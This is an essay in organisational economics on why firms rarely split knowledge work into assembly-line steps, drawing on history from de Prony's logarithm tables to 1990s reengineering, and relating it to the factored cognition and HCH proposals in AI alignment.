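# Why firms rarely run knowledge work as an assembly line, and what that shows about splitting up cognitive tasks

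## What is an assembly line for thinking, and why does it matter whether firms use one?

On an assembly line, an unfinished product moves past a fixed sequence of workers, each of whom does one short step on it. Factories have built most cars and household appliances this way for about a century. Firms seldom organise knowledge work (work whose product is information or a decision) this way, even where each step would be easy.

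On a car assembly line, a door reaches the first station as a painted shell. One worker bolts in the window mechanism, the next fits the lock, and another clips on the trim panel. None of them has to know who will buy the car or why the designers chose that lock, because the door itself shows most of what the next worker needs to know, such as where the bolts go. A toolmaker deciding whether to sell its cordless drills in Poland could run the market analysis the same way. One person would spend ten minutes collecting competitors' prices and hand the file to a second, who would spend ten minutes on the size of the market and hand it to a third, who would start on distribution. Any competent graduate could do each step. But the third person couldn't tell from the price table whether the first left out the discount chains by mistake or because the company would never sell through them, and the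 rest of the analysis depends on which it was. In practice, one analyst, or a few who talk constantly, would do the whole analysis.

Why firms treat the two kinds of work so differently is a question in the economics of organisation. It now also matters for AI, because several proposals for getting AI systems to do hard thinking, or for checking their thinking, depend on splitting that thinking into small pieces.

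### Lines and specialists

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as an ordered sequence of steps, where a step is the smallest unit of work and a job is the set of steps assigned to one worker. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. One person can do all five steps, or five people can do one each, with four handoffs of unfinished work from one worker to the next. Adding steps to a job raises the wage the firm must pay, because the worker has to acquire more skills. Splitting the work into more jobs adds coordination cost, which is the time spent and errors made in fitting separately done steps together.

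An assembly line lies at the narrow end of this range, but it requires more than narrow jobs. Its sequence is fixed in advance, and each step takes minutes rather than weeks. The workers are interchangeable, so someone with brief training can fill in at a station. Each worker also needs little context, which is what they must know about the rest of the work to do their own step well. These features come in degrees. A software project that passes from analyst to designer to programmer to tester has a fixed sequence, but each person may work on it for weeks and read everything that came before, so it only loosely resembles a car plant.

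Knowledge work is often divided by expertise, which is different from running it as an assembly line. Hospitals employ radiologists and anaesthetists, and law firms employ tax lawyers and patent lawyers. A radiologist differs from a worker at one station on a line because the training takes years, no surgeon can stand in, and the radiologist reads the patient's history and joins the case when another doctor asks. The claim about firms is only that, within one field of expertise, they rarely cut a single case into short steps and give the steps to different people. A lawyer who handles only inheritance will still usually take an estate from the first meeting to the last filing. Such a lawyer is a whole-case worker, meaning one person who carries a case from start to finish and calls on specialists only when the case requires them.

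### What a line could gain

Adam Smith gives the classic account of why dividing work raises output in "Of the Division of Labor", the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He describes a small, poorly equipped pin factory where ten men shared about eighteen operations, such as drawing, straightening, cutting and pointing the wire. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that none of them could have made twenty a day working alone and without training in the trade. He attributes this gain of at least 240-fold to greater dexterity, to the time workers save by not switching tasks, and to the machines people invent when they concentrate on a single operation.

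Practice builds dexterity in mental work too. Someone who reads balance sheets all day gets quick at it. But workers can specialise in a product without splitting it into steps, as Smith's nail makers did. A smith who had never made nails could manage two or three hundred bad ones in a day, while boys who had never done anything else made over 2,300, roughly ten times as many. Smith notes that each boy made the whole nail, from blowing the bellows to forging the head. The inheritance lawyer also specialises in this way, and gets much of the benefit of practice with no handoffs. Firms therefore only sometimes need an assembly line to gain the dexterity that comes from specialising.

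It is more doubtful that an assembly line saves switching time in mental work. Smith was thinking of a country weaver who walks between the loom and the field and dawdles a little at each change. An analyst who moves from collecting prices to estimating demand for the same drill changes operations but keeps the case in mind. On a line, the analyst would repeat one operation but switch to a new case every ten minutes, and would have to read up on each one. Whether this saves time depends on how much there is to read.

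Smith's point about machines carries over fairly well to knowledge work. He tells of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string to the handle so that the engine did it for him. Office workers do something similar when they write templates, checklists and spreadsheet formulas. But once a mental step is uniform enough to describe completely, software can often take it over, leaving people with the irregular steps, which suit an assembly line least.

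### The arithmetic of a chain

The more steps a process has, the greater the risk that it fails. Suppose a piece of work takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, the failures are independent, and any one of them ruins the whole. The work then succeeds with probability *q*^*n*. For 100 steps at 99 percent each, that probability is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the work fails almost two times in three. For a 90 percent chance of completing all 100 steps, each step has to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

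The economic form of this idea comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named for the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer writes expected output as

E(*y*) = *k*^α · (*q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ) · *nB*,

where *k* is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everything goes right. Each *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after a worker has done that task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a worker who always costs it 5 percent of its value. Because the terms multiply, quantity can't make up for quality: two mediocre advertising copywriters don't add up to one good one.

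This isn't an argument against assembly lines, because *n* in Kremer's model counts tasks, not workers. Kremer is explicit that splitting existing tasks among more people, so that one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut, doesn't in itself raise the chance of a mistake. A waiter can count as doing one task with a *q* of 0.97, or three tasks (taking the order, serving, collecting the money) with a *q* of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same. An analyst who does all 100 steps alone, at 99 percent each, also ends up at 0.37.

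Whether dividing the work reduces mistakes depends on how it changes the error rates. Suppose each handoff succeeds with probability *h*. A line with a different worker at every step then succeeds with probability *q*^*n* · *h*^(*n*−1), where *q* is now the specialist's success rate. If specialising halves the errors from 1 percent per step to half a percent, but each handoff also goes wrong half a percent of the time, the line succeeds with probability 0.37, the same as the lone analyst. If handoffs go wrong 1 percent of the time, the figure drops to about 0.22. Roughly, when errors are rare, a line makes fewer mistakes only if specialising removes more errors per step than a handoff adds. For a car door *h* is close to one, since anybody can see the state of a half-finished door, but it is lower for the drill analysis.

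The formula also assumes that nobody catches a mistake along the way. Kremer relaxes this assumption with the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. An early mistake there wasted a canvas but not Rembrandt's time. This kind of production works only if the next person can recognise bad work on sight.

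Economists now apply the same multiplication to AI. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb show that when task qualities multiply, automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output, but this is worthwhile only if the AI is reliable at every step.

### Factored cognition and HCH

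The most explicit proposal to build hard thinking out of small pieces is factored cognition. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, set out in *Factored Cognition* to learn whether people could solve difficult problems through small and mostly context-free contributions from agents who don't know the big picture. Its thought experiment starts with someone who has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to answer many questions, but not one about an unfamiliar field of physics. This person can then delegate up to 100 tasks to equally able and motivated copies, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can in turn delegate to 100 copies of its own. With two layers of assistants, the group puts in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which tasks,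 if any, such a scheme could not handle. The scheme was of interest for AI because a machine-learning system could learn to imitate people's small, recorded steps, and developers could then run it many times. People could also supervise the reasoning itself, whereas Ought says that with systems trained end to end they supervise only the final result. By July 2018 Ought had run only informal trials with single users; experiments in which programmers relayed a puzzle to one another came later.

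HCH is an idealised version of the same thing. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that first appeared in 2016. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano proposed this as the best available way to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be. The scheme works only if Hugh breaks hard questions into easier ones, because no work gets done if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, gives the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, and asks for each separately. The copy working on A asks for three smaller lemmas,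 and this continues until some copy gets a lemma it can prove outright. Copies in different branches don't talk to each other, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Nobody knows how much such a tree could do, and estimates differ widely. Another commenter asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano thought this might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass along pointers to material too large to copy out, but he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The tree has plenty of labour, with over a billion person-days, or about three million years of thinking. The disagreement is over whether people who each have a day to understand their part can, by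 passing messages up and down, produce something that none of them understands alone.

Both schemes differ from an assembly line in that the work branches and the workers decide how to split each question as they go. But they share its short steps, interchangeable workers and limited context, which are the features that seem troublesome for the drill analysis. To the extent that these features explain why firms avoid assembly lines, firms' experience is also relevant to factored cognition.

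### What firms' avoidance is evidence of

Firms have strong reasons to organise work cheaply. If a row of less skilled people, each working for ten minutes, could produce the market analysis for less than an analyst's salary, some company would save the money and its competitors would copy it. Offices have mostly not done this, which is evidence about decomposition, the splitting of a problem into parts that people can solve separately and recombine. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument against HCH and similar proposals in 2022.

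The difficulty of knowledge work doesn't by itself explain why firms rarely divide its steps among workers. A worker who handles a whole case already does every step, and dividing the job doesn't make its hardest step any harder. If one step requires an expert, the firm has to employ one, but that doesn't explain why it also pays an expert's wage for cleaning data and formatting tables. The firm must either gain something from this arrangement or be failing to notice a saving. Smith's account of farming shows that work can stay undivided for reasons other than difficulty. Ploughing, sowing and reaping are separate operations, but he observed that the same man often did all of them, because they fall in different seasons and no one could live by reaping alone.

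The evidence can be read in several ways, with quite different implications for AI. An assembly line for thinking may be impossible for many problems. The right way to do one step might depend so much on how others are done (their interdependence) that splitting up the work loses something essential, however many people take part. Even an unlimited tree of Hughs wouldn't help then. Or the line may be possible but more expensive. Suppose it could produce a sound drill analysis in five times the hours. No toolmaker would pay for that, but an AI developer who needs reasoning that people can inspect might, particularly if each worker is a copy of a model that is cheap to run.

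Or perhaps nobody has needed it. Pin-making divides well because people buy pins by the thousand every day, whereas a firm may study the Polish drill market once in a decade and never recover the cost of designing a line for it. Firms may also just be bad at organising this kind of work. Newport, in *the chaotic factory*, compares many knowledge organisations to a car plant full of half-built cars and shouted requests, and asks how long it will be before a more disciplined company down the street appears. If that is a fair picture, the market hasn't yet tested the alternatives, and its verdict on decomposition is worth much less. (More discipline needn't mean ten-minute steps, of course.)

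Different explanations may hold for different kinds of work, but observation can help distinguish between them. If groups with plenty of people and time still fail at problems that one member could solve alone, that favours the view that thinking can't be run as an assembly line. If a firm ran its office as a line, abandoned it and then did the same work faster, that is evidence that the line cost more, and evidence against the view that firms never tried. If lines appear wherever offices handle very large numbers of similar cases, their absence elsewhere may have more to do with volume than with the nature of thinking.

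## Where has mental work been run as a line?

Since the 1790s, offices have several times organised mental work somewhat like an assembly line, mostly for arithmetic and paperwork. The best-known example is a French government office that set out to calculate logarithms by dividing the labour as in Adam Smith's pin factory. Several later examples were called factories or lines, but much of their gain came from something other than splitting each case among many workers.

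### De Prony's tables

France's new metric system divided the right angle decimally, so it needed new trigonometric tables. In 1793 the government gave the job to the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who also had to recompute the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 200,000. According to a story that circulated later, he realised he would not live to finish the work even with three or four able colleagues. Then he found *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, read about the pin factory, and decided to manufacture his logarithms the same way.

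Charles Babbage, the English mathematician and designer of calculating machines, describes in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) how de Prony divided his staff into three sections. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas that many people could most easily work through at once. Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned these formulas into numbers, handed out the work and checked what came back. The third and largest section only added and subtracted. Nine in ten of its members knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

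Addition and subtraction were enough because of the method of differences, which Babbage explains with square numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9 apart, and each of these gaps is 2 more than the one before. Adding the gap to the square gives the next square, and adding 2 to the gap gives the next gap. Someone who starts with a square of 1 and a gap of 3 can continue the table indefinitely this way without knowing what a square is. Logarithms need more columns, and the last column stays nearly constant only over a short stretch, so the second section had to keep supplying new starting values. Within a stretch, though, each row gives a worker all the context needed to produce the next row, much as the half-finished car door does for the next step in its assembly.

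Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, finds that the office was less like a pin factory than the legend suggests. He concludes from the pay records that the third section probably never had more than 20 or 25 people, though Babbage puts it at sixty to eighty and de Prony once claimed 150 to 200. Apart from the people who prepared and checked the sheets, they all did the same kind of calculation side by side, rather than specialising by operation as pin-makers did. One of them, Louis Saget, said when asking for a raise that he could compute 200 logarithms a day. That is roughly a thousand additions or subtractions, but each sheet changed hands only about twice, once on its way to a calculator and once on its way back.

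Two groups did every calculation separately so that comparing their sheets would expose mistakes. If each group gets one entry in a hundred wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both get the same entry wrong only once in ten thousand. Even then, they will rarely write the same wrong digits. This method doubles the labour, but comparing the sheets takes no skill because each entry has one right answer. Two good analyses of the Polish drill market wouldn't match line by line, and comparing them wouldn't show which one was mistaken.

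The office finished around the middle of 1796, having produced two copies of the tables, each in seventeen large volumes. The printer stopped work when France's paper money collapsed, and nobody ever published the tables in full. Roegel adds that even adding and subtracting left a great deal unspecified, and that de Prony probably noticed this too late.

Babbage used the office to illustrate how an employer who splits a job can buy just the skill each step needs, and doesn't have to pay an accomplished mathematician to add. This reason for dividing work, which isn't among Smith's three, had occurred to him while he was visiting factories and workshops. In his pin-making figures, ten people earning between 4½ pence and six shillings a day made a pound of pins for about 13 pence in wages. If the man who whitened the pins, at six shillings a day, had done every step as fast as the others did,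 the same pound would have cost 46 pence.

This is the strongest economic case for taking table-formatting away from the analyst, since it holds even if nobody gets faster. But the saving depends on the wage gap. Babbage's best-paid pin worker earned sixteen times as much as the worst-paid, a boy. In de Prony's office in the winter of 1795–96, according to Roegel, a section chief earned 7,500 francs a year and a calculator 3,750. Having chiefs do the arithmetic would only have doubled its cost, and a few extra handoffs or misunderstandings could use up much of a saving that size.

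### Human computers

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston 2017) describes how these people worked for the British *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables for navigators, and the Royal Observatory at Greenwich. For a long time both offices divided the work less than de Prony had. From 1767 the *Almanac* gave people working at home instructions and printed forms that broke each calculation into steps and specified which of fourteen books of tables to consult. But each computer did a whole month of lunar positions or tides. A second person served as a check on the first, and a third compared the results. At Greenwich in 1838, seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin began filling in a similar form for the position of Mercury after very little instruction.

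These offices had worked out the whole sequence of steps and written it down, but they did not divide the steps among different people. Such a form lets a beginner do a case from start to finish. It provides much of what a line is meant to provide, such as cheap labour, uniform results and short training, with hardly any handoffs.

The *Almanac* moved closer to an assembly line around 1930, when its superintendent, Leslie Comrie, brought in adding machines and punched cards. Before that, he explained, the office would tell one man, W. F. Doaken, to "Do the Moon Transit", and receive copy for the printer four or five months later. After the change, six or seven people shared the job, with perhaps 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30 percent of the whole calculation, a rare direct measurement of how much work coordination adds. The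 new methods were still at least 20 percent cheaper, although Comrie gave these figures while explaining to the Admiralty why the *Almanac* was twelve months behind schedule.

It's hard to say how much of that 20 percent came from dividing the work, because the machines and a cheaper workforce arrived at the same time. The new operators were unmarried women, whom employers then paid much less than men even when the women had degrees. The workers also weren't completely interchangeable, since two of them each needed three months of private lessons from the superintendent before they could do their part.

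Scientific management, the practice of studying each step of a job and prescribing how to do it, entered other offices in the same years. Georges Bolle, head of accounting at the Paris–Lyon–Méditerranée railway, described in 1929 how his department tracked freight on punched cards. His motto was "First organize, then mechanize." The planners considered every detail in advance, including how to number freight categories and which small pictures would help operators code common goods quickly. Bolle thought the gains were enormous, but he wrote that each problem required very laborious mental effort before a machine could handle it.

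The work also tired people in a way that limited how much practice could help. Bolle, who cared a great deal about efficiency, thought an operator could punch at most 300 cards in a six-and-a-half-hour day, and for no more than fourteen consecutive days a month. Psychologists who tested French railway staff on calculating machines in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation. The hand movements became automatic, but the operator had to keep checking the machine and the figures. Daston contrasts this with typing or factory work, where people can let their minds wander while their hands keep working. Smith's gain from dexterity is therefore smaller here, because attention still limits the work however practised the hands become.

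### Claims, leases and applications

Modern offices that handle standard cases have kept some of these methods. McKinsey Quarterly's *Rethinking knowledge work* sorts jobs by complexity and by how much the people doing them depend on one another. It describes software that sends workers tasks and the information they need, in a set order, as common only where both are low, as in call centres, claims processing and other administrative work. Such software is much less common in engineering and software development, and rarer still among lawyers on large cases or bankers putting together a deal. These comparisons are a consultancy's judgement, not a count, but they suggest where firms rarely run knowledge work as an assembly line.

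Even there, many of the systems let one worker complete a whole insurance claim, loan or permit, which is why the industry calls them case-management systems. The software collects the documents and, if one worker is on holiday, sends the case to another. The workers are interchangeable and the sequence is standard, as on an assembly line, but one person may still do all the steps. According to McKinsey Quarterly, productivity often rises by 50 percent with these systems. At one car-leasing company, this was because staff no longer had to search for information and had fewer distractions. If so, the gain came from giving workers context in advance, not from having them work with less of it.

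In SF Magazine, the managing director of The Lab Consulting describes a more literal assembly line at a client, a global insurer. Over 40 percent of applications for new policies arrived with errors or omissions, and some employees took seven times as long as others on identical tasks. The insurer set up what the article calls assembly lines, with detailed instructions for each employee and a daily report on output and errors. Throughput almost tripled.

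A consultant who sells this service has an interest in the result, as a consultancy's magazine does, and the article doesn't compare the insurer with a similar office that changed nothing. The project also eliminated three-quarters of the incoming errors at their source, which would have sped up the work under almost any arrangement. The lines may have helped, but nobody can tell from this account how much.

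The same article cites research by The Work Foundation, a British think tank, to argue that about two-thirds of knowledge work is highly repetitive and so ready for industrial methods. The conclusion doesn't follow, because repetition makes it easier to write a form like the one at Greenwich but doesn't ensure that different people can fill in different parts. An inheritance lawyer's twentieth estate may closely resemble the nineteenth, but the tax return still depends on what the family said at the first meeting.

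### Factories for software

Programming is a harder test because each program is at least partly new. *Software Factories* traces the idea of a software factory to R. W. Bemer, who in 1968 suggested that General Electric build one with standard tools and a database of past projects for managers. At about the same time, M. D. McIlroy of AT&T proposed that programmers systematically reuse existing code. In 1969, Hitachi became the first company to call a software organisation a factory. System Development Corporation, an American firm, followed in 1975–76, and NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu in 1976–77.

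The American factory lapsed in 1978, but the Japanese ones lasted and did well. By the mid-1980s, nearly half the code in Toshiba's delivered systems was reused. In a comparison of 24 American and 16 Japanese projects, the Japanese ones did at least as well on productivity, defects and reuse. The Japanese companies concentrated on project management, quality control and reuse, often for industrial customers who wanted variations on similar systems. Little of their success depended on cutting programming into very short steps. Reuse saves work because somebody has already written and tested the component, so the next programmer can use it by knowing what it does, without taking over anyone's unfinished thinking.

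The best figures on factory methods in programming come from Wipro, a large Indian software company that began borrowing methods from Toyota's car plants in 2004. Toyota's approach, lean production, specifies each task closely, keeps the flow of work simple and exposes problems at once. *Lean Principles, Learning, and Knowledge Work* (Staats, Brunner and Upton, 2011) compares 92 lean development projects with 1,111 others that Wipro finished between 2005 and mid-2007. A project counted as lean if its team had taken a short training course, genuinely tried to apply the ideas and used at least one of the techniques, such as a board showing each person's tasks for the week.

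On average, lean projects used 9.4 percent fewer hours than Wipro had estimated, compared with 4.8 percent fewer for other projects. They finished 4.9 percent ahead of schedule, compared with 0.8 percent for the others. The hours advantage held up when Staats and colleagues paired each lean project with a similar ordinary one. The schedule advantage was no longer statistically significant once they also matched projects on the amount of code, and the number of defects didn't differ significantly in any comparison. The gains are modest and measured against estimates. They might reflect better managers choosing lean methods, although the two groups of managers had similar performance ratings.

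Of the lean principles, the teams made the least progress with specifying tasks closely, because programmers seldom do the same task twice. Some of the clearest improvements came from recombining divided work. In one team that fixed defects, ten developers kept waiting for a single tester. The team made testing part of the developers' own job, had each check a colleague's work, and dropped redundant reviews. The number of defects it fixed rose from 1.3 to 2.0 per engineer per week. Another team had split itself into three groups, for web pages, databases and the software in between. It reorganised to build complete features instead.

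A third team was upgrading a client's website, which used 680 page components. On earlier projects of this kind, one group rebuilt the pages while another converted all the components in bulk. This time the team worked through the pages one by one, converted a component only when a page needed it, and found that 200 weren't needed. Converting components is easy to describe and hand over, but a separate group doing it in bulk would have had no way to know that nearly a third of them were unnecessary.

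Staats and colleagues conclude that a problem should be fixed soon after it arises, where it arose, and by the person who caused it. A programmer who hears about a mistake right after making it still remembers how it happened, and one manager at Wipro thought such a programmer would also avoid repeating it. Wipro's experience therefore shows that ideas from car plants can help knowledge workers, but it offers much less support for splitting programming itself into small steps and passing it from person to person.

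### Where lines work, and how they end

The offices that came closest to an assembly line had an enormous amount of one kind of work. Babbage insisted that division of labour pays only with great demand and large capital. De Prony needed hundreds of thousands of entries, and Comrie could reuse his instructions for the lunar tables the following year. The material was also uniform before it reached the workers, either naturally, as with numbers, or because somebody had standardized it, as with Bolle's freight codes. The offices could also check a step easily, by doing it twice or by checking the figures against one another.

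Just as important, little happened partway through that changed the earlier steps. The Moon's orbit, for example, didn't change while six people were calculating it. By contrast, one of Wipro's clients switched programming platforms after the first phase of a project, and the team had to stop for two weeks of training. A bank's client may suggest a completely new structure for a deal, or a key witness in a lawsuit may become unavailable. On a line, everyone whose finished step is affected has to hear about the change and remember or relearn what they did, while a worker who handles the whole case can simply change the plan.

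None of these offices ran the design work itself as an assembly line. Skilled people still chose the formulas, broke them into additions and decided who needed which instructions, and these jobs were not split up. The line reduced the number of such people but made the office more dependent on them. This matters for factored cognition, where the workers must also split up the task, and do so afresh for each question.

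The work that suits a line is also the easiest to mechanise. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace de Prony's whole third section. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) describes the general pattern with a product that takes three operations. At first, one craftsman performs all three with three tools. As the market grows, three workers perform one each, which makes every operation simple and regular enough to mechanise. Then a single machine does all three, and one worker tends it. The line is a middle stage that ends when the machine replaces its workers and the handoffs between them.

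That stage can last a long time. Nearly a century passed between Babbage's book and the adding machines at the *Nautical Almanac*, and using them at first took more people and more handoffs, because each machine could do only part of a calculation. Software tends to shorten the stage. On one Wipro project, reviewers had been checking by hand whether code followed the client's rules. Once the team put the rules into the programming software, it flagged violations as developers typed. Claims systems likewise often contain rules that help decide whether to pay.

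A count of today's offices therefore understates how much mental work people can divide into small steps, because machines have already taken over many of the best candidates. Nobody is now employed to do arithmetic on the scale of de Prony's tables. That arithmetic suited a line, and later machines, because each step needed almost no context. Its success is good evidence that such work divides well, but little evidence that the same is true of an analysis in which the third person has to know why the first left out the discount chains.

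## What happened when firms took office assembly lines apart?

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, some American insurers, lenders and banks stopped passing each case through a series of narrow jobs and had one worker handle the whole case. They reported much faster service, and some also got more work out of each employee. Loan and insurance applications are more like the drill analysis than logarithm tables are, because one fact about the customer can affect several steps. But the firms usually bought new software, trained their staff and raised wages at about the same time, so merging the jobs can't account for all of the improvement.

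### Hammer's case against the line

Michael Hammer, a former MIT computer scientist who ran a consulting firm, called this kind of change reengineering. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), he argued that companies had got little from their computers because they used them to speed up procedures from the age of paper. Only one department at a time could work on a paper file. In the decades after World War II, well-educated professionals were also scarce, while people who could read and follow a rule were plentiful. Firms therefore gave clerks small pieces of the work and sent information up to the few people who could interpret it. By 1990, a shared database could show a file to everyone at once, and far more workers had the education to act on it.

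Hammer thought that firms no longer needed the old arrangement but still suffered from its problems. Every handoff added a wait and a chance of error, and nobody saw enough of the case to respond when something unusual happened. At one electronics company, five groups handled each order between the sale and the installation. The first group had to get from the customer every fact that a later group might need, and questions that came up at the fourth or fifth step went back to the first. The company replaced this with one representative per order, who oversaw the whole process. Hammer's general rule was that one person should perform all the steps in a process.

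His best-known example involves a different remedy. Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers, while Mazda employed five. Even allowing for Mazda's size, Ford reckoned that its department was five times too big. The clerks had to match 14 items across the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time on cases where the three disagreed. Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices and had the clerk at the loading dock check each delivery against a database. It needed 75 percent fewer people where it introduced this system. Nearly all of what Ford had paid these clerks was a cost of coordination. It saved the money by removing the need to reconcile the documents, while different people still did most of the remaining steps.

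Hammer also admitted that many of these office lines were never designed. In his account, a founder hands a chore to an employee, who improvises, hires others as the business grows, and passes on a collection of special cases. If the lines arose this way, the gain from removing them is evidence only against poorly designed lines, and a carefully planned one might have done better.

### Mutual Benefit Life

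The main example of whole-case work in Hammer's article is Mutual Benefit Life, then the eighteenth-largest life insurer in the United States. An application went through as many as 30 steps, including credit checks, quotations and underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms). It could pass through five departments and 19 people. Processing took 24 hours at best, but usually between 5 and 25 days.

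Most of that time was spent moving the file from one department to the next. Another insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in its offices and received 17 minutes of work. In eight-hour working days, that is more than ten hours of waiting for every minute of work. That insurer may be an extreme case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Case Management and the Integration of Labor*, which draws on more than fifteen firms, reports that elapsed time in many insurers was about ten times the time spent on useful work.

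Mutual Benefit created the job of case manager, who handled an application from its arrival until the company issued the policy. The case manager's computer could pull data from systems across the company and ran an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to the facts of a case. Case managers could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor about a difficult application, but they kept control of the case. Hammer reports that the average processing time fell to between two and five days, that the company cut 100 field office positions, and that case managers could handle more than twice the previous volume of new applications.

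Other accounts differ from Hammer's. Davenport and Short (1990), in *The New Industrial Engineering*, describe the old process as an assembly line with 40 steps, 12 functional areas, 80 separate jobs and more than 100 people. Hammer's figure of 19 may count only the people who handled one application, while theirs counts everyone in the departments. The results are harder to reconcile. In the same summer that Hammer reported a doubling of volume, Davenport and Short described a pilot project that had not yet reached its goal of raising productivity by 40 percent, though managers expected it to within months. The company had also found that some cases needed specialists, such as lawyers and medical directors, and clerical help from pools of typists. The later account in MIT Sloan Management Review describes one person assisted by two others, a turnaround of two to six days instead of an average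 of 22, and costs down by more than 40 percent.

That account also calls the company financially troubled. New Jersey's regulators took it over in July 1991. Its property investments caused the collapse, as it had put nearly 40 percent of its assets into commercial real estate and mortgages (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The collapse is therefore not evidence against case managers, but it prevented anyone from seeing how the arrangement would work over ten years at the firm that made it famous.

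It's unclear how much of the improvement at Mutual Benefit came from the software. The collections division of the US tax authority, another of the cases in MIT Sloan Management Review, had split the work on each late taxpayer among six functions, and staff lost much time looking for files. The agency first brought in a new computer system, which by itself greatly improved collections and led to large staff cuts, though morale fell and more people left. It later gave whole cases to teams, and both productivity and job satisfaction then improved. Since software helped the tax authority that much before it had whole-case teams, software may well account for a good part of the improvement at Mutual Benefit too.

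The new job also needed different people. Mutual Benefit had deliberately hired and trained disadvantaged people from the area, and few of them could master the case manager's work. Some of them picketed the headquarters. The personnel department wanted to grade the job as clerical because case managers sat at a computer and supervised nobody. The team that had designed the job had to argue that case managers should earn more than underwriters. A firm that merges jobs gives up the saving on wages that Babbage described, and Mutual Benefit could afford this only if its better-paid staff processed many more applications.

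The people who made these examples famous were also selling the method. Hammer and his collaborators at the Index Group, a consulting firm, had collected stories of successful redesigns and built a business on them, according to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*. Hundreds of companies followed. Studies in the early 1990s reported that 70 percent or more of reengineering projects had made things worse, and from 1995 the three most influential founders publicly apologised for having forgotten about people. Many of the projects were mainly rounds of layoffs, so the failure rate doesn't measure whole-case work as such. Pacific Bell, for example, announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs before it had worked out how many people the new processes would need. But with so many reported failures, a handful of selected successes can't show what a typical firm would gain.

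### IBM Credit and the cost of waiting

IBM Credit lent customers the money to buy IBM's computers. Its story comes from *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), the bestseller that Hammer wrote with James Champy. Loch (1998), in *Operations Management and Reengineering*, retells it and tries to work out why the change helped. A request for credit used to pass through a sequence of specialists. One checked whether the borrower was creditworthy, another drew up the loan agreement, another set the price, and so on, with a queue in front of each. IBM Credit replaced them with generalists who structured a whole loan with the help of a new computer system, and kept a small pool of specialists for difficult cases. The average time fell from seven days to four hours. (MIT Sloan Management Review has five functions and a fall to six hours.)

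To see how much of such a gain could come from merging jobs alone, Loch simulated an office where jobs arrive at an average rate of 0.75 an hour and each consists of four tasks. A task has a 97.4 percent chance of going smoothly, in which case it takes an hour on average. Otherwise it runs into a problem and takes 8.69 hours on average. The mean length of a task is therefore

0.974 × 1 + 0.026 × 8.69 ≈ 1.2 hours,

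and an average job contains 4.8 hours of work. If each of four workers does one kind of task, each is busy 0.75 × 1.2 = 90 percent of the time. Nine jobs in ten go through with no problem at all (0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90), and the remaining tenth account for a quarter of the work.

Loch compared three ways of organising this office. In the first, jobs pass through the four workers in series. In the second, called triage, somebody spots the problem jobs on arrival and sends them to a specialist, while other workers each take routine jobs through all four tasks. In the third, all the workers work in parallel, each doing whole jobs of any kind. Loch also tried the series and parallel offices with a rule that routine tasks go before problem ones.

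| Arrangement | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|
| Series | 110.6 hours |
| Series, routine tasks first | 49.2 hours |
| Triage | 17.8 hours |
| Parallel | 13.1 hours |
| Parallel, routine tasks first | 5.2 hours |

A job in the basic series spends about 106 of its 110.6 hours waiting, because workers who are busy 90 percent of the time have little slack for clearing a backlog. While a worker spends 8.69 hours on a problem, six or seven more jobs arrive. Even if every later task goes smoothly, the worker finishes one job an hour while 0.75 come in, so the backlog takes about 26 hours to clear. The next worker may be idle in the meantime but can't help, because each worker does only one kind of task. In the parallel office, anyone who is free takes the next job, so nobody sits idle while a job waits, and a problem ties up one of the four workers without blocking the others.

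How much this matters depends on how irregular the tasks are. If jobs arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait for the first worker in the series as

*W* = λ · E[*S*²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

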